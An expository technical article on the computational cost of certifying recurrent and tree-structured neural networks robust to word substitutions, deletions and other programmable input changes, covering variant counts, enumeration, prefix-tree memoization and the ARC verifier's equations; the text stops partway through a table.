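# The computational cost of proving sequence models robust to changes in their input

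## Sequence models, permitted changes and what a verifier must prove

A sequence model is a neural network that reads its input one element at a time, for instance a sentence word by word, and returns an answer such as a label. Small edits to the input can change the answer even when they preserve its meaning. Researchers call such edited inputs adversarial examples. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) gives one from film reviews. A classifier correctly labelled a sentence complaining of an "astonishing lack of passion or uniqueness" as negative, but labelled it positive after two synonyms changed "astonishing lack" to "astounding absence".

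Testing can find failures of this kind, but a test that finds none gives little information about untested variants of the input. Robustness verification aims to prove that no permitted variant causes a failure. The amount of computation this takes depends on how the model computes its output and which changes to the input are permitted.

### The recurrent cell and the tree cell

A recurrent network applies one function, the cell, over and over. It keeps a state, which is a vector of numbers that summarises the input so far, and updates the state at every symbol:

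h_i = cell(x_i, h_{i-1}), starting from h_0 = 0.

Here x_i is the i-th symbol, in practice a vector that stands for a word (its embedding). After the last symbol, an output layer turns the final state into one score per label, and the highest score wins. Tai, Socher and Manning (2015), in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, write the plainest common cell as

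h_i = tanh(W x_i + U h_{i-1} + b),

where training sets the matrices W and U and the vector b. Earlier words influence the next state only through h_{i-1}. Two sentences that begin with the same words therefore pass through the same states until they part.

The plain cell is hard to train on long inputs, because the gradients that guide training can grow or shrink exponentially along the sequence. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a memory cell c_i, a further vector that passes from step to step, and three gates that control it. A gate is a vector with entries between 0 and 1, which the network computes afresh at each step from x_i and h_{i-1}. With ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the update is

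c_i = (input gate) ⊙ u_i + (forget gate) ⊙ c_{i-1}

h_i = (output gate) ⊙ tanh(c_i),

where u_i is a candidate update of the same form as the plain cell. A forget gate near 1 preserves the old memory and one near 0 erases it. The input gate sets how much of the candidate enters the memory, and the output gate sets how much of the memory shows in h_i. For bookkeeping, Zhang and colleagues join h_i and c_i into a single state, so that an LSTM again has the form cell(x_i, h_{i-1}).

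Newer recurrent designs still update a state step by step, but the update is simpler. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies several, including Mamba and minGRU, whose layers compute h_i = a_i h_{i-1} + u_i. The factor a_i and the added term u_i depend on the recent input but not on the state, whereas an LSTM's gates depend on both.

Tai and colleagues extended the LSTM from chains to trees. In the binary version of their Tree-LSTM, the words sit at the leaves of a sentence's parse tree, and every inner node v combines the states of its two children:

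h_v = treecell(h_left, h_right).

The gates work as before, except that each child has its own forget gate. The cell can therefore keep most of the information from a verb phrase and discard the noun phrase beside it. If every node has only one child, the tree is a chain and the Tree-LSTM reduces to the ordinary LSTM.

### Robustness as a bound on the worst case

Let S(x) be the perturbation space of an input x, meaning the set of all permitted variants of x, with x itself included. A model F is robust on x, whose correct label is y, if

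for all z in S(x), F(z) = y.

The definition does not specify what S(x) contains. *S-GBT* (2026), a method for word substitutions, allows any number of words to be replaced, each by one of its nearest neighbours among the word vectors. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, instead let every input vector move by a distance of up to ε. This makes S(x) infinite, so its members cannot all be checked one by one.

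Verifiers usually work with an equivalent statement about a loss. Take a function L(z, y) that is negative when the model labels z correctly and zero or positive when it does not. One such function is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the right one, if ties count as errors. The model is then robust on x exactly when

max L(z, y) over all z in S(x) is below 0.

A proof of robustness does not need the exact maximum loss, only an upper bound on it that is negative. A verifier can therefore replace the set of variants, or the set of states they lead to, with a simpler set that contains it, and bound the loss over that set. This replacement is called abstraction. An attack searches S(x) for a damaging variant, and the worst loss it finds is a lower bound on the maximum, which can refute robustness but cannot prove it. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness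 to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, point out that search may badly underestimate the worst case and abstraction may badly overestimate it.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input when some permitted variant of it changes the answer. It is complete if it certifies every robust input. Running the model on every member of a finite S(x) is both sound and complete. Zhang (2024), in *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software*, explains that complete verifiers need algorithms that take a lot of computation, so most practical tools use less computation and sometimes abstain.

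A sound verifier may abstain even when the input is robust. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, a and b, and the loss is 0.5 − a − b. The original input ends in the state (1, 0) and its only variant ends in (0, 1). The loss is −0.5 in both cases, so the model is robust. Suppose the verifier then merges the two states into the smallest box that contains them, which records only that a and b each lie between 0 and 1. The box also contains (0, 0), where the loss is +0.5. Neither input ends in that state, but the verifier can't rule it out because the box doesn't record that one number is 1 whenever the other is 0. The best upper bound it can give on the loss is therefore +0.5, and it has to answer "unknown".

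More computation can sometimes complete a proof that failed at first. In an illustrative case from Lin and Hong, the right label's score is at least 0.18 and the best wrong label's score is at most 0.21, so the bounds overlap and the proof fails. Their verifier then splits the possible values of one neuron at zero and bounds each half separately. The bounds become 0.23 and 0.19 on the positive half, and 0.27 and 0.17 on the negative half. The right label scores higher on both halves, so the input is proved robust. However, the number of cases can double with each additional neuron the verifier splits.

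Verifiers described as "sound" in this literature are generally sound only for exact real arithmetic. Deployed networks round their numbers, so a proof may not hold for them. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built adversarial networks that detect and exploit the order and precision of floating-point operations. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates hold for the real-arithmetic network, not for a deployed 32-bit one.

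### A language for permitted changes

For text, S(x) must be defined explicitly, and the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues introduced a small language for doing so. Their 2021 paper presented a verifier for LSTMs based on it. A transformation T in this language is a pair (φ, f). The match function φ takes s consecutive symbols and returns 1 if T applies to them. The function f then gives the set of permitted replacements, each t symbols long. The domain length s and the range length t depend on the edit. Deleting a word has s = 1 and t = 0, replacing a word with a synonym has s = t = 1, duplicating a word has s = 1 and t = 2, and swapping two neighbouring words has s = t = 2.

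Each transformation comes with a budget δ, the largest number of times it may apply to one input. A full specification is a list of such pairs:

S = {(T_1, δ_1), …, (T_m, δ_m)}.

To produce a variant, one picks non-overlapping substrings of x that match the rules, without exceeding any rule's budget, and replaces them all at once, so no rule can act on the output of another. The 2020 paper gives the example "This house is nice", with one rule that replaces "nice" by "enjoyable" or "pleasant" and another that swaps adjacent vowels. "This huose is pleasant" is a permitted variant, but a version that also swaps the "ea" of "pleasant" is not, because those letters were not in the original. A budget is a maximum, so a rule that may replace "nice" twice can still replace it only once in a sentence that contains it once.

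The 2021 paper uses the phrase "to the movie". One rule deletes "to" or "the", another replaces "movie" by "film" or "movies", and each has a budget of 1. The complete perturbation space is this:

| Deletions | Substitutions | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | to the movie |
| 1 | 0 | the movie; to movie |
| 0 | 1 | to the film; to the movies |
| 1 | 1 | the film; the movies; to film; to movies |

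That makes nine variants. The single word "movie" is not among them, because it would take two deletions. Each row of the table is a sub-budget, which specifies exactly how many times each type of change is used. In general there are ∏(δ_k + 1) sub-budgets, which here is 2 × 2 = 4.

A certificate's usefulness depends on the word lists that the rules use. The rules can produce phrases such as "to movie", which is hardly English, and the model must still label them correctly to pass. The certificate guarantees nothing about synonyms missing from the list. The experiments in the 2020 paper allowed only five words to be deleted ("and", "the", "a", "to" and "of") and let each word change only to its closest synonym in a paraphrase database, provided the part of speech matched.

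### Cell evaluations as the unit of cost

A cell evaluation is one application of the recurrent cell to a symbol and a previous state, or of the tree cell to two child states. Reading "to the movie" takes three cell evaluations. Reading all nine variants from scratch takes 21, since three of them have three words and six have two.

The unit suits the problem because the model does nearly all its computation in the cell, as do the verifiers that push sets of states through it. The count depends on the input, the permitted changes and the algorithm, not on the graphics card or the quality of the code. Zhang and colleagues state the complexity of their 2021 verifier in the same unit.

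However, some evaluations take much more computation than others. An LSTM step multiplies matrices whose size grows with the state, and a verifier that handles a set of states does more arithmetic per step than the model does on a single state. Interval methods, which keep a lower and an upper bound for every number, need two forward passes instead of one, according to the 2021 paper. Tighter methods can take far longer. On the same 100 film-review sentences, the interval verifier averaged 0.17 seconds per sentence, while POPQORN, an older verifier that bounds the network with linear functions, averaged 12.7 minutes, about 4,500 times as long. Gates add to the computation in such methods because they multiply two uncertain quantities, which *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) describes as a significant burden.

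The count also excludes memory use. Storing a state avoids recomputing it but takes up space. The LSTMs in the 2021 experiments had 100 numbers in the hidden state and 100 in the memory cell, so a single box of states needs 400 bounds, a lower and an upper bound for each number.

The count also does not show whether the work can run in parallel. A graphics processor can apply the cell to many variants at once, but each step of an LSTM along a sentence needs the result of the previous step. Two methods with equal counts may therefore take very different amounts of time. Zhang and colleagues wrote special versions of their verifier for particular transformations to use more of the processor's parallelism, and these ran faster than the general version.

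### Measuring robustness over a test set

Three measures carry these definitions from one input to a whole test set. Exhaustive accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly on every member of S(x). Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. Attack accuracy is the share that stays correct under a particular attack. In the 2021 paper the attack is HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose promising edits, and an input counts as correct if the model gets the original and the five strongest edited versions right. The measures always stand in the same order:

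certified accuracy ≤ exhaustive accuracy ≤ attack accuracy.

The left inequality is soundness, applied to every input in turn. The right one holds because an attack tries only some of the variants.

How far apart they lie varies enormously. The 2021 paper reports the following percentages for LSTMs on SST2, a set of film-review sentences with positive or negative labels, where up to two stop words may disappear and up to two words may turn into synonyms:

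| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Attack | Exhaustive | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.6 | 71.9 | 68.9 | 4.6 |
| With the verifier's loss bound | 82.5 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 72.5 |

The normally trained model is robust on more than two thirds of the sentences, but the verifier can prove this for fewer than one in twenty. Low certified accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model is fragile, because the verifier's bounds may just be loose on that model. Training against those bounds nearly eliminates the difference between the share of sentences on which the model is robust and the share the verifier can prove, but it lowers ordinary accuracy by about two points.

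A later correction illustrates the same point for the verifier. The 2021 paper reported a certified accuracy of 55.4% for up to two duplicated words and two synonym substitutions. Zhang raised the figure to 58.7% in the 2024 thesis, after finding that the code had included some cases with three duplications. Exhaustive accuracy stayed at 64.0%. The old code was sound because it covered every permitted variant, but it also required the model to withstand changes outside the specification.

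Exhaustive accuracy is the preferred measure, but it is the first to become impractical to compute as more changes are permitted. When Zhang and colleagues raised the budgets for duplications and synonyms together from 1 to 5, they reported certified and attack accuracy for the whole range, but exhaustive accuracy only for budgets up to 3.

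## How many variants an input has

The phrase "to the movie" has nine variants under two small rules, while a film review can have more than any computer could list. The count depends mostly on how many positions may change at once, so capping that number greatly reduces the count.

### A free choice at every position

Suppose that every word may change, whatever happens to the others. If the word at position i has m_i alternatives, the position offers m_i + 1 choices, because the original word may also stay. A variant is one choice at each position, so an input of L words has

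|S(x)| = (m_1 + 1)(m_2 + 1) ⋯ (m_L + 1)

variants. A word without alternatives contributes a factor of 1. Twenty words with 8 alternatives each have 9^20 variants, about 1.2 × 10^19.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, used a space of this kind for IMDB film reviews. Each word had at most 8 alternatives, its nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors that keeps antonyms apart. The median review had 10^31 variants and the largest number was 10^271. About 33 words with 8 alternatives each are enough to reach the median, and about 284 to reach the maximum. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 24,389 have no neighbours and so cannot change. The exponent therefore depends on the number of changeable words, which can be well below the length of the review.

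The product is correct only if a change at one position does not affect the choices at the others. An earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues, from which the word lists came, broke this condition because it replaced words one at a time and recomputed the alternatives from the altered text, so one change could permit or forbid another. Jia and colleagues instead computed every list from the original text and let each word change only once. They still used a language model to filter out nonsensical substitutions, but they scored each candidate with the original words around it. Allowing only one change per word also limits drift in meaning. Chains of substitutions link 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so unlimited repetition could give a single position thousands of choices instead of nine.

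### At most δ changes

Now let every position have the same number m of alternatives, and let at most δ positions change. To make exactly j changes, one first picks the j positions, which can happen in C(L, j) = L!/(j!(L − j)!) ways, and then picks one of m alternatives at each of them, which gives m^j combinations. Adding up over the permitted values of j gives

|S(x)| = Σ_{j=0}^{δ} C(L, j) m^j.

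If δ = L, the binomial theorem turns this sum into (m + 1)^L, the product for free choices. For 20 words with 8 alternatives each, the numbers are:

| Changes | Variants with exactly this many | Variants with at most this many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 160 | 161 |
| 2 | 12,160 | 12,321 |
| 3 | 583,680 | 596,001 |
| 4 | 19,845,120 | 20,441,121 |
| 20 | about 1.2 × 10^18 | about 1.2 × 10^19 |

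When the number of changed words goes from j to j + 1, the middle column grows by a factor of m(L − j)/(j + 1). This factor is 160 at the first step, then 76, 48 and 34, and it stays above 1 until 18 words have changed. Without a budget, the average variant differs from the original in nearly 18 of its 20 words, so a certificate for the whole space mostly covers sentences that keep almost none of the original wording. A budget of 2 or 3 keeps only the variants close to the original, which are a tiny fraction of the total.

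Published counts match the formula. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) modelled typing errors by giving each character one alternative, a neighbouring key, so m = 1. They report that the largest spaces in their film-review test set had 206, 21,116 and 1,436,026 members for budgets of 1, 2 and 3, which are the formula's values for L = 205. Their example sentence, "you 've seen them a million times .", has 26 letters, so up to three errors give 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 variants besides the original.

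Real synonym lists differ in length from word to word. The term C(L, j) m^j then becomes a sum over all sets of j positions, in which each set contributes the product of its numbers of alternatives. Mathematicians call this sum the elementary symmetric polynomial e_j(m_1, …, m_L), and the count is

|S(x)| = Σ_{j=0}^{δ} e_j(m_1, …, m_L).

If three words have 2, 1 and 3 alternatives, one word can be changed in 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 ways, two in 2·1 + 2·3 + 1·3 = 11 ways, and all three in 2·1·3 = 6 ways. A budget of two changes therefore permits 1 + 6 + 11 = 18 variants, counting the original. Without a budget there are 3 × 2 × 4 = 24, because each word can also stay unchanged.

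The variants can be counted quickly even when there are too many to list. A program reads the words in order and keeps, for each j up to δ, the number E_j of ways to make exactly j changes so far. At a word with m_i alternatives, it adds m_i times the old E_{j−1} to E_j, because the word is either kept or replaced by one of its alternatives, which counts as one change. This takes about L × δ multiplications.

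For a given total number of alternatives, an input has the most variants when the alternatives are spread evenly across its words. The 20 words above have 160 alternatives in total, which give 12,321 variants for δ = 2. If the same 160 belonged to only five words, 32 to each, there would be 10,401 variants, because a variant cannot change the same word twice. The total affects the count more than the spread does. In the word-level experiments of Huang and colleagues, no sentence had more than 48 single-synonym variants, and the largest space for δ = 3 had 5,136 variants, compared with 1.4 million for typing errors.

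### Growth with the length of the input

For a fixed budget δ and a long input, the last term of the sum dominates and is close to (mL)^δ/δ!. The count is a polynomial in L of degree δ, so doubling the length multiplies it by roughly 2^δ. Going from 20 to 40 words, with 8 alternatives each, raises the count from 12,321 to 50,241 for δ = 2 and from 596,001 to 5,108,801 for δ = 3. Without a budget, doubling the length squares the count, which reaches about 1.5 × 10^38 for 40 words.

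The number of variants grows exponentially again if the budget δ grows in proportion to the input length L. If one word in ten may change and each word has m = 8 substitutes, an input of 20 words (δ = 2) has 12,321 variants, one of 40 words (δ = 4) has 379,442,241, and one of 80 words (δ = 8) has about 4.9 × 10^17. In general, C(L, δ) is at least (L/δ)^δ, so with δ = L/10 and m = 8 there are at least (10 × 8)^(L/10) variants, which is about 1.55^L.

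Researchers often call these spaces exponential without saying in what variable. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their transformations can define a space exponentially large in the length of the input. This is true without a budget, or with one proportional to the length. For the fixed budgets in their experiments, the growth is polynomial, though a polynomial of high degree can be just as unmanageable in practice. Huang and colleagues describe the growth as exponential in δ, which is fair while δ is small, although the table above shows that each further change multiplies the count by less than the one before.

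### Deletions, duplications and swaps

A deletion rule can change a chosen word in only one way, so it behaves like a substitution with m = 1. If d words in the input match the rule and the budget is δ, there are Σ_{j=0}^{δ} C(d, j) ways to apply it. Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the example of deleting stop words from "They are at school", where "are" and "at" are the stop words. With a budget of 1, the variants are the original, "They at school" and "They are school". A budget of 2 adds "They school". Duplications follow the same formula, except that d is usually the input length L, since any word may be duplicated.

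Swaps of neighbours need more care, because each one occupies two positions and no position may take part in two swaps. To count the ways of making exactly k swaps, glue each swapped pair into a single block. The L symbols become L − k blocks, of which k are pairs, and any choice of k blocks is possible. There are therefore

C(L − k, k)

ways. For 20 symbols this gives 19 ways to make one swap, 153 to make two and 680 to make three. Choosing two of the 19 neighbouring pairs without the restriction would give 171, and the missing 18 are the choices in which the pairs overlap. The same argument covers any rule that replaces s consecutive symbols and matches everywhere: k applications can be placed in C(L − k(s − 1), k) ways. For a fixed budget the count is still a polynomial of degree δ, so two swaps give on the order of L² results, as the 2020 paper notes.

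Without a budget, the swap counts for all k add up to a Fibonacci number, 10,946 for L = 20. The total also grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.62 per symbol, but far more slowly than the factor of 9 per word for free substitution.

### Different edits that give the same string

The formulas count ways of editing an input. For substitutions, this equals the number of distinct strings, provided that the alternatives at each position differ from one another and from the original word, because each change can then be identified by comparing the variant with the original position by position. Deletions shift the later words, so this comparison no longer works, and different deletions can produce the same string. For example, deleting either "very" from "a very very good film" gives the same sentence. For deletions, the formula therefore gives only an upper bound on the number of distinct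 strings.

Coding theorists have studied this problem for channels that lose symbols. A run is a maximal stretch of identical symbols, and *Non-asymptotic Upper Bounds for Deletion Correcting Codes* (2012) notes that deleting any symbol of a run gives the same string. One deletion therefore produces as many distinct strings as the input has runs. In *A characterization of the number of subsequences obtained via the deletion channel*, Liron (2012) gives the extreme case of a string of n zeros, which has only one result after t deletions, while other strings can have exponentially many. Counting runs is not enough when there are several deletions. The string "abab" has four runs of length one, and there are six ways to delete two of its symbols, but three of these leave "ab", so there are only four distinct results. No simple formula covers every case, and researchers still work with bounds.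 Li, Wang and Fu (2026) improved the bounds for alphabets of more than two symbols in *On the Number of Subsequences in the Nonbinary Deletion Channel*.

Insertions are more regular, because the number of distinct results depends only on the length n of the input and the size q of the alphabet. A single insertion can put any of q symbols in any of n + 1 places, which gives q(n + 1) possible edits. Some of these produce the same string, because inserting a symbol just before an identical one has the same effect as inserting it just after. Counting only the insertions in front of a different symbol, plus the q insertions at the end, gives n(q − 1) + q distinct strings.

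These counts matter for specifications that allow any edit. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, permit every string within a given Levenshtein distance of the input. This distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. They note that single replacements can number in the tens of thousands. For instance, a text of 300 characters over an alphabet of 70 has 300 × 69 = 20,700 single replacements, 20,770 distinct results of one insertion and at most 300 of one deletion. At distance 2 the total approaches a billion. Word lists and match conditions keep the count much lower because they leave most words with few alternatives or none.

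### Several transformations at once

When two rules apply to different words, every result of one can combine with every result of the other, so the number of variants is the product of the two counts. The phrase "to the movie" has nine variants because there are three choices for deletion and three for substitution.

If the rules compete for the same words, the product is too large. Let each of 20 words be open to deletion or to replacement by one of 8 synonyms, with a budget of 1 for each rule. The separate counts are 21 and 161, and their product is 3,381. However, 160 of these combinations would delete a word and also replace it, which the rule against overlap forbids, so 3,221 remain. For general budgets δ_1 for deletions and δ_2 for substitutions, the number of ways is

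Σ_{i=0}^{δ_1} Σ_{j=0}^{δ_2} C(L, i) C(L − i, j) m^j,

because the substitutions must choose among the L − i words that survive. With both budgets at 2, the 20 words have 2,122,291 edited versions, compared with 12,321 for substitutions alone.

The largest term in the number of variants grows like L^(δ_1 + δ_2), so two rules with small budgets together have the effect of one rule with a large budget. Different kinds of edits can also produce the same variant. For example, if a letter can be replaced by one on a neighbouring key, either two substitutions or one swap can change "po" to "op".

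The number of variants rises quickly in real data. In the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, a 56-token review had at most 68,002 variants with up to four stop-word deletions and two synonym substitutions. Four character deletions and two character substitutions gave 7,499,469 variants, even with edits limited to the first 30 characters. When edits could affect all 300 characters, there were 20,252,321,116 variants with only one substitution allowed. In the 2021 experiments, up to five duplications and five synonym substitutions gave about 10^10 variants.

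### Variants and sub-budgets

The product of (m_i + 1) over the positions of the input is the number of variants when there is no budget. It looks similar to the product of (δ_k + 1) over the transformations in the specification, which is the number of sub-budgets. The number of merged states in the verifier of Zhang and colleagues depends on the second product, not the first.

For "to the movie", the product over positions is 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, since "to" and "the" may each stay or go and "movie" has three forms. The budget of one deletion removes the three variants in which both words are gone. The product over transformations is only 4. The difference is much greater for sentences in which each word has 8 synonyms (the last row counts ways of editing, since deletions can coincide):

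| Permitted changes | Sub-budgets | Variants, 20 words | Variants, 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 synonyms | 3 | 12,321 | 50,241 |
| Up to 3 synonyms | 4 | 596,001 | 5,108,801 |
| Up to 2 synonyms and 2 deletions | 9 | 2,122,291 | 37,291,381 |

The number of sub-budgets depends on how one writes the specification but, for fixed budgets, not on the length of the sentence or the number of synonyms. A single rule that replaces any word with a synonym, with a budget of 20, has 21 sub-budgets. Twenty rules for twenty different words, each with a budget of 1, allow the same 1.2 × 10^19 variants of the 20-word sentence but have 2^20 = 1,048,576 sub-budgets.

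## Checking every variant, with and without shared prefixes

The most direct way to prove robustness is to run the model on every member of S(x) and compare each answer with the correct label. This is exhaustive verification. It works for any model and never has to abstain. Reading a string of n symbols takes n cell evaluations, so the cost is the total length of all the variants. With substitutions, every variant has the length L of the original, and the cost is

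L × |S(x)| cell evaluations.

Without a budget, |S(x)| is the product of the numbers of choices at each position. The number of evaluations is linear in |S(x)|, but each additional word with 8 alternatives multiplies |S(x)| by nine. The 20-word sentence with 8 alternatives per word takes about 2.4 × 10^20 evaluations. If at most two words may change, it takes 12,321 × 20 = 246,420 evaluations.

The check can stop at the first variant the model gets wrong, so a fragile input may need only a few runs. A robust input has no such variant, so the check has to go through every variant.

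### Enumeration in practice

Huang and colleagues counted this cost for convolutional networks. These have no recurrent cell, so the unit is the forward pass, which is one run of the whole network on one input. Each of the 2,951 variants of their "million times" sentence takes a pass. The most passes that any sentence in their test sets required were as follows:

| Permitted changes | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 |
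|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, film reviews (SST) | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| Typing errors, film reviews (SST) | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| Typing errors, news articles (AG News) | 722 | 260,282 | not given |

The AG News figures fit a text with 721 changeable characters, for which the counting formula gives about 62 million variants with up to three errors. This explains the missing entry. On the film reviews, the researchers could check up to three typing errors but not four, which would have required about 73 million passes for the longest sentence. Synonym lists are much shorter, and with those they could check up to five changes.

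They also plotted the share of SST sentences verified against the number of forward passes, for a model trained to be easy to verify. Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs two passes for any sentence and any budget. It verified about as many sentences as enumeration, which took several orders of magnitude more passes. The two passes don't include IBP's initial step, which sends every single-error variant through the network's first layer separately. For the longest sentence, this step adds 206 first-layer computations, far fewer than the 1.4 million full passes needed for enumeration.

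This advantage depends on the permitted changes. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted the same method to arbitrary insertions, deletions and replacements of characters, it had to run the early layers on every variant. For one version of their AG News classifier, enumeration took 29.1 seconds per text at one edit and IBP took 31.5. The largest text had 85,686 variants. At two edits, enumeration ran out of time on all four datasets, since a second edit multiplies the number of variants by thousands and would increase the time per text from half a minute to days.

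### The prefix tree

For a recurrent model, plain enumeration repeats a lot of work. "To the movie" and "to the film" both begin with "to the", so the cell reaches the same state after those two words. A verifier can store that state and reuse it for both phrases, which is called memoization.

A prefix tree of the variants shows how much computation sharing prefixes saves. The root is the empty string, each step down adds one symbol, and each node is a prefix of at least one variant. The verifier evaluates the cell once for each node below the root, using that node's symbol and its parent's state, so the number of evaluations equals the number of these nodes.

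The nine variants of "to the movie" have these prefixes:

- one word: "to", "the"
- two words: "to the", "to movie", "to film", "to movies", "the movie", "the film", "the movies"
- three words: "to the movie", "to the film", "to the movies"

That makes 12 evaluations instead of 21.

The order in which a program visits the nodes affects how much memory it needs, but not how many nodes it visits. If it follows one branch to its end before starting the next, it only has to keep the states along the current branch, at most one per word. If it goes level by level, a graphics processor can evaluate a whole level at once, but all the states of that level must fit in memory. For the 20-word sentence with two changes, the last level has 12,321 states, which take about 10 megabytes if each is an LSTM state of 200 numbers. Some current models have far larger states. *HiState* (Pan, Wang and colleagues,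 2026) reports that 32 saved states of the language model Qwen3.5-9B take about 1.6 gigabytes for the recurrent part alone, or about 50 megabytes each. At that size, a level of 12,321 states would need over 600 gigabytes.

### How much sharing saves

Start with free substitution, where each of L words has m alternatives. There are (m + 1)^i prefixes of length i, so each level of the tree is m + 1 times as large as the one above it. Adding up the levels gives

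(m + 1) + (m + 1)² + ⋯ + (m + 1)^L ≈ (1 + 1/m) × |S(x)|.

With m = 8, sharing prefixes takes about 1.1 evaluations per variant, while plain enumeration takes L. Sharing therefore reduces the number of evaluations by a factor of Lm/(m + 1), which is nearly L. For 20 words, the factor is 17.8.

Sharing prefixes saves much less computation when there is a budget on the number of changes. Once a prefix has used up its changes, the rest of the sentence must match the original, so the tree continues from there as a chain without branches. The verifier must run each chain separately, even though they all consist of the same words, because they start from different states.

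To count the nodes, assign each one to the variant that continues from it with the original words. A variant then owns the nodes from its last changed word to the end of the sentence, and its earlier nodes belong to variants with fewer changes. If j of the L words change, the stretch from the last change to the end has an average length of (L + 1)/(j + 1) over all choices of positions. With two changes in 20 words, each variant has on average 21/3 = 7 evaluations of its own. The total for δ = 2 is

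- 20 for the original sentence,
- 160 × 10.5 = 1,680 for the variants with one change,
- 12,160 × 7 = 85,120 for the variants with two,

which comes to 86,820, compared with 246,420 for enumeration. The general formula is

nodes = Σ_{j=0}^{δ} C(L + 1, j + 1) m^j − 1,

where the −1 removes the root. For variants with exactly j changes, the cost falls by a factor of (j + 1)L/(L + 1). The variants with δ changes usually dominate, so the overall saving is about δ + 1:

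| Words, budget | Enumeration | Prefix tree | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words, δ = 2 | 246,420 | 86,820 | 2.8 |
| 20 words, δ = 3 | 11,920,020 | 3,151,140 | 3.8 |
| 40 words, δ = 2 | 2,009,640 | 688,840 | 2.9 |
| 40 words, δ = 3 | 204,352,040 | 52,539,080 | 3.9 |
| 20 words, no budget | about 2.4 × 10^20 | about 1.4 × 10^19 | 17.8 |

These are averages over all positions, and the result for a particular sentence depends on where the changeable words are. Suppose only one of the 20 words can change, and it has 8 alternatives. Enumeration takes 9 × 20 = 180 evaluations wherever that word is. If it is the last word, the tree has 19 + 9 = 28 nodes. If it is the first word, the variants share no prefix and the tree has 180 nodes, so memoization saves nothing.

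The same is true of typing errors. An LSTM processing the 35 characters of the "million times" sentence one by one would need 2,952 × 35 = 103,320 evaluations to check the original and all its variants. Sharing prefixes reduces this to 29,338, one for each node of the prefix tree. That is a reduction by a factor of 3.5, and the maximum for three errors is about 4.

Memoization cannot do much better than enumeration because different variants end at different nodes, so the tree has at least as many nodes as there are variants. Sharing prefixes therefore reduces the work by at most a factor equal to the length of the longest variant. The median film review of Jia and colleagues has 10^31 variants, so even a reduction by a factor of several hundred would leave at least 10^31 evaluations. With a fixed budget, the tree still grows like L^(δ+1), the same power of L as enumeration, with a smaller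 constant. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that memoization "still incurs a combinatorial explosion".

A verifier also cannot save work by leaving part of the tree unexplored, because a single failure there would mean the model is not robust. Partial exploration is more useful when the aim is to bound a probability. *BEAVER* (2025), a verifier for language models, builds a prefix tree over a model's possible responses instead of the variants of its input. At any point in the search, it can use the explored and unexplored branches to compute sound bounds on the probability that a response meets a given requirement.

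### Exact equations for the sets of states

A program could build the prefix tree by merging the common beginnings of all the variants, but it would have to list every variant first. ARC (Abstract Recursive Certification), a 2021 verifier by Zhang and colleagues, instead starts from equations that describe the same states directly in terms of the transformations.

Recall that a transformation T_k has a match function φ_k and a replacement function f_k, and that it turns s_k symbols into t_k symbols. Let S now stand for one sub-budget, that is, an exact number of uses for each transformation. Define

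H(i, j, S) is the set of states the model can be in after reading a string of length i, made from the first j symbols of x by applying each transformation exactly as many times as S specifies.

Before any input there is only the starting state, so H(0, 0, ∅) = {h_0}, where ∅ is the sub-budget without any changes. For every other set, look at the last of the j original symbols. Either it stayed as it was, or it belongs to a block that some transformation rewrote. The set is therefore a union of two parts:

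H(i, j, S) = { cell(x_j, h) : h in H(i−1, j−1, S) }

  ∪ ⋃_k { cell(z, h) : z in f_k(x_{j−s_k+1} … x_j), h in H(i−t_k, j−s_k, S−T_k) }.

The first line covers the case where the symbol is unchanged. The second line covers each transformation T_k that S uses at least once and whose match function accepts the last s_k symbols. S−T_k is the sub-budget S with one fewer use of T_k. Since z can have several symbols, cell(z, h) means running the cell over them in order, starting from h. If z is empty, the result is h. A set with a negative index is empty.

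Zhang and colleagues proved by induction that the equations yield exactly the states in the definition. The proof relies on the rule that replacements do not overlap and that no transformation acts on the output of another. Removing the last symbol or block leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. The set of final states of all variants is then the union of H(i, L, S) over all lengths i and all ∏(δ_k + 1) sub-budgets, where L is the length of x.

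Take the first two words of "to the movie" and the rule that deletes "to" or "the". The aim is to find H(1, 2, {del}), the states after exactly one deletion from "to the". Two smaller sets come first:

- H(1, 1, ∅) = {cell("to", h_0)}, because nothing has changed.
- H(0, 1, {del}) = {h_0}, because deleting "to" leaves the empty string.

If "the" stays, the deletion must have happened earlier, so the first line applies the cell to "the" and the state in H(0, 1, {del}). The result is cell("the", h_0). If the rule deletes "the", the second line copies the state from H(1, 1, ∅) without running the cell at all. Together,

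H(1, 2, {del}) = {cell("the", h_0), cell("to", h_0)}.

These are the states after "the" and after "to", and only the first is new. Up to this point the equations have taken three evaluations, counting the one for the unchanged phrase "to the". The last word adds nine more:

| Sub-budget | States before the last word | Forms of the last word | New evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 1 | 1 | 1 |
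| one deletion | 2 | 1 | 2 |
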